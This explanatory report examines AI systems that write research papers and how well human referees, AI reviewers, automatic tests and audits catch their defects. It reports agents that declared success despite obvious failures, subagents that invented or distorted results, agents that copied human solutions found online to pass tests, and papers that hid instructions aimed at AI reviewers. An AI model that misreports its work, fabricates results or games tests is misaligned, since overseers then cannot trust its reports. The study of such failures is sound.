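*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known submission of this kind. Sakana, whose first AI Scientist did badly in the test by Beel and colleagues, worked with university researchers to submit three papers by the new version to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The team later published the experiment in *Nature* as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

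Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and they accept more preliminary work. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results, meaning reports of methods that failed. It accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent for the main conference.

The researchers made several choices before any referee saw the papers. The system proposed about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, and about twenty more when asked for real-world applications. The researchers picked three of these. For each one, the system ran the whole project several times from different random starting points and wrote a manuscript each time, and the researchers chose the best manuscript. Lu and colleagues say they based their selection on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and whether the manuscript had the right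 format. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Referees knew that some submissions might come from an AI system and could decline to review such papers, but they did not know which ones they were. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any AI paper that succeeded, because researchers had not yet decided how to publish such work. The organisers said they would probably have accepted the paper otherwise.

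The paper is about training neural networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as unfamiliar arithmetic expressions. It adds a training penalty for sharp changes in the network's representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help and sometimes made results worse. The referees liked the clear account of a failure. They asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked, and for tests on other tasks and network designs.

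Yamada and colleagues then examined the paper and its code themselves and found more serious faults. The training and test data overlapped by about 57 per cent. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and the text treated one type of network as no worse than another when a different graph showed it doing clearly worse. The description of the penalty could also easily mislead readers into thinking that it applied to the network's hidden states, which carry information from one step to the next. The code applied it to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol.

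At least one referee seems to have been misled. The team published two of the three reviews with permission. The referee who gave a 7 summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state and reported a confidence of 4 out of 5. The other published review has a score of 6 and a confidence of 2, which on the form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

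The overlap matters a good deal in a paper about generalisation, because if the network has already seen many of the test expressions, the test partly measures memory, and a penalty that helps with new expressions could look useless. Reviewers at a workshop on negative results are also unlikely to suspect this kind of fault, since a broken experiment can produce the same disappointing numbers as a method that doesn't work. The team had checked that the code implemented the idea, and submitted the paper with the overlap in it. They nevertheless called the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, which seems generous. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

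The system succeeded in one of three attempts, which are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. If each paper had had the 70 per cent chance of success typical of the workshop's submissions, one or none would have succeeded 22 per cent of the time. The result therefore does not show that the papers were worse than the human ones.

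Lu and colleagues used an automated reviewer to score a larger sample of papers, generated with many different language models. Scores rose with the model's release date. On papers from 2025, the reviewer matched ICLR's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers), the same as one NeurIPS committee achieved against the other in 2021. But the reviewer was more lenient, passing 52 per cent of the papers ICLR had rejected, while the corresponding figure for the human committees was 17 per cent. At ICLR's acceptance rate of 32 per cent, the conference would have accepted only about 43 per cent of the papers the reviewer passed, compared with 57 per cent for a human committee. The reviewer also reads only the manuscript, so the rising scores may partly reflect better writing.

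### A main-conference paper with human help

Zochi, a system from the developer Intology, met a higher standard. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading computational linguistics conference, had accepted a paper by Zochi into its main proceedings. The paper was on getting language models to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation.

It is less clear how much of the work people did. Kirgis and colleagues write that human involvement was limited to preparing the manuscript, but their table of earlier experiments also lists internal review and the rebuttal, in which authors answer the referees. This matters because authors' replies can change a paper's scores, as they did at ICLR. If people checked Zochi's paper before submission and then defended it, the acceptance is evidence about people and software working together, and the software might have done worse alone.

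### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe a conference they organised in October 2025, where every paper had to have an AI system as its main author. It received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253 for soundness, significance, clarity and originality, and rated each paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average rating of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers based on the AI and human reviews.

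| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The second column of figures covers only the 79 papers that had a human review. Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by more than two and a half points on average, out of a possible five. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while its human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the positive results.

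The organisers' report gives no average for the human scores, but the gaps between Gemini's scores and the experts' allow a rough estimate. If Gemini nearly always scored papers higher than the experts did, as its high average suggests, then the experts' average was at most about 3.3, because no score can exceed 6. A 3 is a borderline rejection on the NeurIPS scale, which the conference used. The AI reviewers had given the same 79 papers an average of 4.0 or more. Some of the difference between the AI reviewers' scores and the experts' is probably regression to the mean.

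The experts read none of the papers that the AI reviewers had ranked low, so we can't tell from the conference how many good papers those reviewers rejected. The organisers had tuned the AI reviewers' instructions on papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025 until the AI scores tracked the human ones as closely as possible. People presumably wrote most of those papers, so the tuning may not carry over to papers written by language models.

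The models did catch real errors. All three flagged a contradiction between one paper's abstract and its content, and one model flagged a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A reader can find such contradictions without the code. Bianchi and colleagues also ran automatic checks for doubtful references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, and found such instructions in two papers. They describe no check of the papers' code.

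A panel of three models may also raise a narrower range of points than a panel of three people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0 per cent of their points, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect points than the best human reviewer, although their correct points were more often significant and well supported.

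Authors at Agents4Science had to state how much of the work AI had done at each stage. They reported that it had done at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage in 23.3 per cent of submissions, but in only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Roughly 12 per cent of these almost fully automated papers were therefore accepted, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. Human guidance may have improved the papers, or better researchers may have been more inclined to step in.

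These figures depend on what authors chose to declare, and the counts differ. The organisers' percentage works out to about seven almost fully automated papers among those accepted, while *The Denario project* (2025), which describes another system with a paper at the conference, reports five. Denario's developers liked the originality of their accepted paper. But they had run its experiments on a laptop with very little data, and they thought the paper needed improvements and a further analysis before it could go to a journal.

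### The missing denominator

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a chain of six agents for writing machine-learning papers and tried it on four projects. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science after passing both AI and human review.

The conference's statistics count this work as one submission and one acceptance, but Trehan and Chopra report that three of their four attempts failed. A referee who saw only the submitted paper could not have known how often the same agents had gone wrong. Trehan and Chopra's list of recurring faults helps to explain the three failures. The agents drifted from the planned method when it proved hard to implement, lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks, and declared success despite obvious failures. They also fell back on defaults from their training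 data, knew too little about the subject, and designed weak experiments.

Suppose two developers each announce one accepted paper. The first developer's system wrote four papers, and the developer submitted all of them. The second developer's system wrote 400, and people read them and submitted the best four. Referees accepted one of the four papers from each, but a customer who asks each system for a single paper should expect very different results. The first system has produced an acceptable paper about once in four attempts. The second may have done so once in 400, or it may have written many good papers that nobody submitted.

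To interpret an acceptance, a reader needs to know how many ideas, runs and manuscripts came before it and how many submissions were rejected. The rejections are the easiest of these to disclose. Yamada and colleagues reported their rejections and the roughly forty ideas, but wrote that they wanted to learn whether the system could produce at least one successful paper, "not what fraction of the time it can do so".

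Lu and colleagues defend the human selection by arguing that the system would have produced the same papers without it, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether a machine wrote the successful paper, but it doesn't help a reader judge how far to trust the system's next one. The people who selected the submissions also read the code, which the referees did not have to do. That check deserves part of the credit for any soundness in the three papers, and a user who skips it should expect worse papers.

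Agents4Science published both its submissions and its acceptances, so we can calculate an acceptance rate for the whole conference, which was about 19 per cent of complete submissions. But the organisers did not report how many projects were abandoned before each submission, so an author with ten failures and one good paper would look the same as one who succeeded at the first attempt.

### References to papers that do not exist

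Referees sometimes miss defects that anyone could check for without code or special knowledge. For example, a language model can invent a reference with a plausible title and authors, but searching for the title will usually show that the paper doesn't exist.

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers from the conference. NeurIPS had accepted 5,290, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. They found 100 confirmed fabricated references in 51 papers, about 1 per cent of those scanned (another passage on GPTZero's page gives 53 papers). At least three referees had reviewed each of these papers, so about 150 reviews or more failed to keep the references out.

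Some of them were hard to overlook. One reference named its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, two others began with "Firstname Lastname", and several had preprint numbers that ended in a row of Xs. Others were closer to careless errors, such as one that cited a real paper but left out two of its authors, added another and named the wrong conference. A single paper contained 13 of the 100 references.

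GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and fabricated references, so it profits from alarm about both. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. The company claims its tool is more than 99 per cent accurate and says a member of its staff checked every flagged reference. The published list is better evidence than either claim because readers can look up the references themselves.

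Researchers without GPTZero's commercial interest have found the same problem elsewhere. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one fabricated reference. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 fabricated references, identified through cautious manual checks, in 14 papers on computing education. At the field's SIGCSE technical symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

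An invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong. The NeurIPS board suggested to Goldman that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. The board also said it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag invented references. According to Tian, about half of the 51 papers were probably written by AI or relied heavily on it. That estimate is less reliable than the list of invented references, because software for detecting AI-written text often makes mistakes.

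GPTZero scanned only accepted papers, so its count excludes any fabricated references that led referees to reject a paper. Referees may have caught most fabricated references or almost none. Finding out would require scanning all 21,575 submissions to the main track and comparing the results with the reviews.

AI-written papers are likely to contain more invented references. At Agents4Science, a program searched the web for every reference and found at least one doubtful entry in about 56 per cent of the complete submissions. This figure is not comparable with the 1 per cent at NeurIPS, because it includes rejected papers and a failed search does not prove that a paper doesn't exist. Several authors also complained that their AI systems had invented references. If referees at a leading conference can pass "Firstname Lastname", there is little reason to expect them to notice when a plausible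 description doesn't match code they haven't opened.

### Graded by the people who asked the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew the exact question, so they used what they call a shadow evaluation. An AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors, who have spent months on the problem, grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer because it isn't on the web.

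The team used two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, by a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, studies whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN paper, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. The goal is an alarm that goes off only when new data differ from the old in a way that harms the model's accuracy.

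The team gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. The model had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and full access to a computer and the web. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the team granted when the agents reported that their drafts were still below the standard for acceptance. The team also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no hints about either question.

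| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The graders rejected both papers. The Personas paper got its best mark for originality, because the approach seemed new to David Africa, one of the original authors, and the results were new to the field. Africa rejected it mainly because of how the agent tested the idea. The agent chose its five main traits by hand and trained the model on small sets of text that it had written or generated itself. Its main measure of a trait was the share of words that appeared on a list for that trait. This measure was partly circular, because a model trained on typically cheerful text will use more words from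 the cheerful list whether or not its personality has changed in any deeper sense.

On the TabPFN question, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The paper also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is chance. Nguyen recognised it as either identical to one earlier method or a fraction of another, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting descriptions was right. A referee from a neighbouring area might not have recognised either method.

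Both agents, like The AI Scientist-v2, got mostly negative results. Referees at a workshop for negative results found such a paper informative. Nguyen asked whether the negative results supported the general conclusion, and they did not.

The faults that led to rejection were visible in the manuscripts. Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or distorted a result, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check, caught the error each time. The shadow evaluations are therefore informative about an agent's scientific judgement, but much less informative about how well expert graders detect hidden defects, because the final papers seem to have had few.

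The logs show how the papers became so weak. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours. Both agents spent less than half of their model credits. They could request reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

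The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had rated the FARS papers more highly than people did, recommended accepting early drafts. The other automatic reviewers were much harsher, but both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent that chooses among its own drafts can evidently be misled by a lenient score, as a person can.

To find out whether the model or the framework had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own framework. This agent used up its $3,000 in a little over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found and used real data of the right kind, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. But it again ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and reported a negative finding. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The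 original authors' published scores cover only the two Opus papers, so this assessment is by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Two cases and interested graders

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at this kind of research. Both were open-ended, and an agent might do better on narrower ones. Newer models might also do better, and the team plans to test some of them. The team disclosed its full count of attempts, which included two early trials with Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning. Those papers were so poor that the team did not send them to the graders.

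The graders are co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. They also had their own answers to the questions, which may have made other approaches look worse to them. Africa's review contains some evidence of this. He wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. An ordinary referee would not have held that against the AI's paper. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

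The graders also did not score any human work for comparison, either by people given the same question and six days or from ordinary NeurIPS submissions. NeurIPS accepted about 24.5 per cent of main-track papers in 2025, so two typical submissions would both be rejected about 57 per cent of the time. The rejections alone are therefore weak evidence that the agents did worse than an ordinary author. The scores of 1 and 2 are stronger evidence because they are well below the borderline, although nobody knows how strict these two graders usually are.

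Bias probably doesn't fully explain the verdicts, because most of the objections do not depend on taste. Anyone can see that a word list is a poor test of a model trained on the same kind of words, or that a few failed attempts do not prove a task impossible. The automatic reviewers, which had no rival paper to defend, made several of the same criticisms. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Outside experts can repeat the grading for the Personas question, since the team has released that agent's paper and logs, but the team is withholding the TabPFN ones until the original paper is public.

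No paper in these experiments went to both blind referees and the people who knew its question best. The AI Scientist-v2's success and the two rejections also differ in the model, the topic and the standard of the venue, so comparing them cannot show how much harsher specialists are. A fairer test would send the agents' papers to ordinary referees among human submissions, and give the original authors an unlabelled mixture of human and AI answers to their question.

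## Human inspection inside working pipelines

The referees and specialists in these trials judged finished papers. People who run a research system can step in earlier by choosing ideas, commenting on plans or reading code, and they usually decide which results to release. Developers rarely measure what each step contributes.

### Where people step in

Jansen and colleagues gave CodeScientist 57 papers to draw ideas from and ten pieces of working code for common tasks such as calling a language model or plotting a graph. A language model wrote many of these pieces, and people then corrected them.

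An expert chose which ideas to run, mostly by discarding bad ones. Most of the ideas closely resembled one another, and text-comparison software left many duplicates in place. The expert also skipped ideas that looked too hard to implement or had obvious faults in method. This is easier than predicting which of two reasonable methods will work better, a task on which the experts tested by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance.

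For each chosen idea, the expert wrote a few sentences of advice, such as a suggestion for a better metric, and the system took them into account in its plan. Such a comment takes almost no effort and can prevent a badly designed experiment, but it can't catch a fault the system introduces later, when it writes the code. The final check on the code and logs was meant to catch those faults, and it removed seven of the 13 discoveries that outside reviewers had passed.

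No human checks FARS's work until the paper is written. Software accepts or rejects each proposal, and after repeated rejections the system goes ahead with the best draft, so some projects may start from a proposal that was never accepted. Tang and colleagues had people check the few papers they posted on a preprint server. The rest went straight onto a public web page, and the only organised human check came later, from the volunteer reviewers.

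### Running the system with less help

Jansen and colleagues also tried CodeScientist with fewer human steps. In a pilot, the system generated and ran 100 ideas on its own, and two of the resulting discoveries passed an internal review, a success rate of 2 per cent. In the main study, an expert chose and commented on 50 ideas, and six discoveries passed, a rate of 12 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be luck, since a gap this large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if the two set-ups were equally good.

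The comparison still doesn't show what the expert added, because the set-ups differed in several ways. In the pilot, nobody chose the ideas or commented on them. The two discoveries also faced only the internal review, while the six had passed an outside panel too. Choosing ideas might explain the whole gap. Jansen and colleagues recall that an early automatic version often repeated ideas and failed more often during debugging. An expert who removes duplicates and unworkable ideas raises the success rate per idea without making any single result more trustworthy.

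In the other comparison, the researchers reran the same 50 ideas without the expert's comments, changing nothing else, and four of the same six discoveries reappeared. The two missing discoveries may have nothing to do with the comments, because CodeScientist writes different code each time it runs, even from an identical plan. The researchers report no second run with the comments, but if such a run had a 70 per cent chance of recovering each discovery, it would recover four or fewer of the six about 58 per cent of the time.

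Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are too small to support firm conclusions. A test with a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 12 to 8 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would need about 880 ideas with comments and 880 without. At five runs per idea and about $4 per run, the computing would cost around $37,000. If the system flagged results as often as it did in the main study, an expert would then have to audit nearly 700 candidate discoveries.

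Agent Laboratory, one of the systems that Luo and colleagues tested with their puzzle, can also run alone or with a person giving feedback at each stage. Its developers, Schmidgall and colleagues, reported in 2025 that this feedback improved the overall quality of the research. But reviewers contribute ideas as well as corrections, so the improvement doesn't show how many errors they caught. According to Jansen and colleagues, the human evaluation of Agent Laboratory consisted of ratings, without a code review, so hidden defects could have gone unnoticed in both modes.

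### Ten papers a day

Careful review only helps if reviewers have time to do it. FARS finished a paper every 2.5 hours, nearly ten a day, so giving each paper three reviews would take about 29 reviews a day. The volunteers wrote 282 reviews in 23 days, about 12 a day, and left 26 of the 166 papers unread. If FARS had kept running during those 23 days, it would have produced about 220 more papers.

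Tang and colleagues turned away most volunteer applicants and asked the 88 they chose to review five to ten papers each, which would have produced at least 440 reviews. But 33 of the 88 never submitted a review, and the other 55 averaged about five, the low end of what the team had asked for. A developer who plans to rely on volunteers should probably expect a similar shortfall, especially if the project is less unusual than this one.

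### What happened when a company doubled its output

Software companies now face the same problem and keep better records of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

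The developers reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The records cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of new pull requests as written by AI.

| Measure | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
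| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent, and because the total also tripled, the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The number with written human comments grew by about two-thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The records can't show whether reviewers read those carefully before approving them.

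The two usual signs of trouble changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91 to 85 per cent. Pull requests with the AI label merged about as often as others once the researchers accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change. They point out that these results are weak evidence about quality, because the people and programs that decide what to merge had also changed. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

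The other sign is that the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of fixing the fault. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes, of which 60 are faulty, and later notice and revert a third of the faulty ones, which is 20 reverts, or a rate of 2 per cent. Now suppose that lighter review lets in 100 faulty changes and that developers, who know the code less well, notice and revert only a fifth of them. The revert rate is still 2 per cent, but 80 faulty changes remain instead of 40.

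Developers can also repair a fault with a new pull request, which AI tools make quick to write. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. This check would miss a fault that took a month to appear or that a colleague fixed. The researchers see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out hidden downsides.

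One company's experience may also not fully apply elsewhere. This company gave its staff AI tools with no spending limit and had a public target to meet. Its AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. In contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because they were narrower in scope. The company's AI-labelled pull requests were larger than the rest.

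Research code gives even fewer signs of a fault than commercial code. A fault in a product may crash it or annoy a customer, who then complains. In the invented paper about the game-playing agent, the unread memory causes no crash, and the agent's high score gives nobody a reason to look for a fault.

### Does anyone understand the code?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects. The projects produced more code, but human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from accounts that run fleets of agents. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

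Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person who gives it doesn't understand the work. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain its design, code and methods without help from an AI. Those people would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do that yet. If they failed, they would have to stop work on that piece until they fixed the problem.

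Auditing a sample of work would reveal bad habits more reliably than single defects. If auditors examine one piece of work in 20, they have a 5 per cent chance of picking any given faulty piece. But a team that understands only half of its work would fail at least one of five audits 97 per cent of the time. The prospect of an audit might also make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. It is unknown whether that would hold for someone supervising hundreds of agents.

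### Automatic tests in place of reviewers

One way to save reviewers' time is to run every candidate and keep those that pass a test or get the best score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such tests with human judgement on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of real problems from open-source software, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests.

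METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in the benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They did not know which solutions came from people. Nearly all the AI solutions had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human solutions. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

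The maintainers refused some solutions for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or not solving the problem. Only the second group has the hidden defects that matter for research, so the figure of one half overstates how often the tests passed code that did the wrong thing. The figure also depends on judgements that were far from consistent, since the maintainers refused nearly a third of the solutions their own projects had once merged. They worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models could not respond to criticism as a human contributor would. Newer models might do better.

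METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller test, had found a wider gap. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the hidden tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but one of these lacked part of the main function and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken to write theirs.

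In several runs, the agent had found the human solution online. METR removed these runs after reading them, since a copied solution passes the tests as easily as an original one. Tests reliably filter out code that fails to run or gives wrong answers on the cases they cover. Both METR studies show this on AI-written work, but also that much is left for people to judge. In research, someone must also decide whether the score measures what the paper claims. In the game-playing example, the extra moves would raise the agent's score, so a system that kept the highest scorers would keep that experiment.

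### AI reviewers alongside people

AI reviewers can read every paper, which human panels often can't. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference that reviewed its submissions in autumn 2025, all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in stages, used a programming tool to test equations and snippets of code, and searched the web for related work. It gave no scores or recommendations.

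The organisers then asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. Respondents also found that AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and gave too much weight to minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

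These are opinions from people who chose to answer. The survey drew 2,009 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 9 per cent of those reviews. Authors were more favourable than reviewers, but an author can appreciate a long list of suggestions without knowing whether the review missed a serious flaw. The system also worked from the paper alone, so it could not have found a mismatch between the paper and its code.

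*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of Nature-family papers, offers a stricter test because its 45 scientists judged each criticism separately. They spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. A criticism met the standard if it was correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms met it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those of the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human reviewer.

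About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review. Some came from the supplementary material and code, which 74 per cent of the papers included and which human reviewers often skip. In one case, an AI reviewer quoted a line of code that solved an equation without any safeguard and reported that the program crashed on certain inputs. Reading the code could expose some of the defects that reviewers miss when they read only the paper.

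The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses that the AI reviewers shared and people did not. Three of these caused most of the incorrect criticisms: misunderstanding the conventions of a subfield, losing track of details across long papers and many files, and exaggerating small faults. Losing track of details is worrying for code audits, which depend on connecting a sentence in the paper with a few lines in a long program. A single AI reviewer raised 27 per cent of the points a given human reviewer had made. A second human reviewer raised 26 per cent of them, so the low overlap is normal, but replacing a person with a model would still lose most of that person's points.

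King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for AI reviewers. They used 124 drafts that academics had submitted to a Harvard service for prepublication feedback, and 134 reviews of those drafts by well-paid experts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims roughly one-third as often as the human reviews.

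That last result conflicts with the study by the 45 scientists, in which AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best human reviewer. A newer model may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different papers and checked claims in different ways. Most of King and Worthington's comparisons used one AI to judge another's work, although they tested for bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and having editors repeat some of the judgements.

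Their study also examined a different kind of review from the one a research pipeline needs. The service told human reviewers to be constructive and comprehensive, not to decide whether a paper was good enough to publish. A reviewer who wrote two pages of useful advice but missed a fatal error could do well in such a comparison. King and Worthington did not plant errors or measure whether the reviews led to better papers. They cite two other recent comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reports on 119 medical articles raised more varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

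None of these three studies was designed to test reviews of AI-written research. The journal papers date from 2020 to 2025, and many of the academics' drafts predate ChatGPT, so people probably wrote most of them. AAAI-26 must have received some papers with much AI-written text, but the survey did not separate them from the rest. An AI reviewer that performs well on human work might do worse on papers by a similar model if it fails to detect the errors that both models tend to make. The best evidence on AI-written work is the audit by Luo and colleagues, in which a model with access to the logs and code caught most of the flawed projects but also raised many false alarms.

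### Checking mathematics by machine

Mathematicians can make an AI reviewer's warnings easier to verify by asking for a counterexample, a specific case in which a theorem fails. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent preprints. It reported major errors in about 6 per cent of 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026, and in 1.5 per cent (only two) of 137 papers from August and September 2026.

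Gehrunger thinks that some authors had probably run an AI check before posting and fixed what it found. He also suggests that more of the recent papers contain AI-written arguments, in which a model may find it harder to spot errors. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody knows how many errors the papers contained. The search was also limited to counterexamples, so it couldn't detect a wrong proof of a true theorem.

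A proof assistant such as Lean closes that gap. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a missing step even if the surrounding text would convince an expert. This works equally well on proofs by people and by machines. The *FrontierMath Erdős* test used such checks on every AI solution.

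People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. If it contains a condition that no number can satisfy, the program will accept an almost empty proof, because the claim is then trivially true. Such mismatches could be common, since most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős problems did not address the intended question. Writing the formal statement before the AI starts would prevent many of them, but a mathematician must still check that statement and find out whether the result is new.

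Most experimental research has no theorem to check. A programmer could in principle try to prove formally that the code makes the game-playing agent read its memory before each move, but anyone who thought to check this could do so much faster by reading the code.
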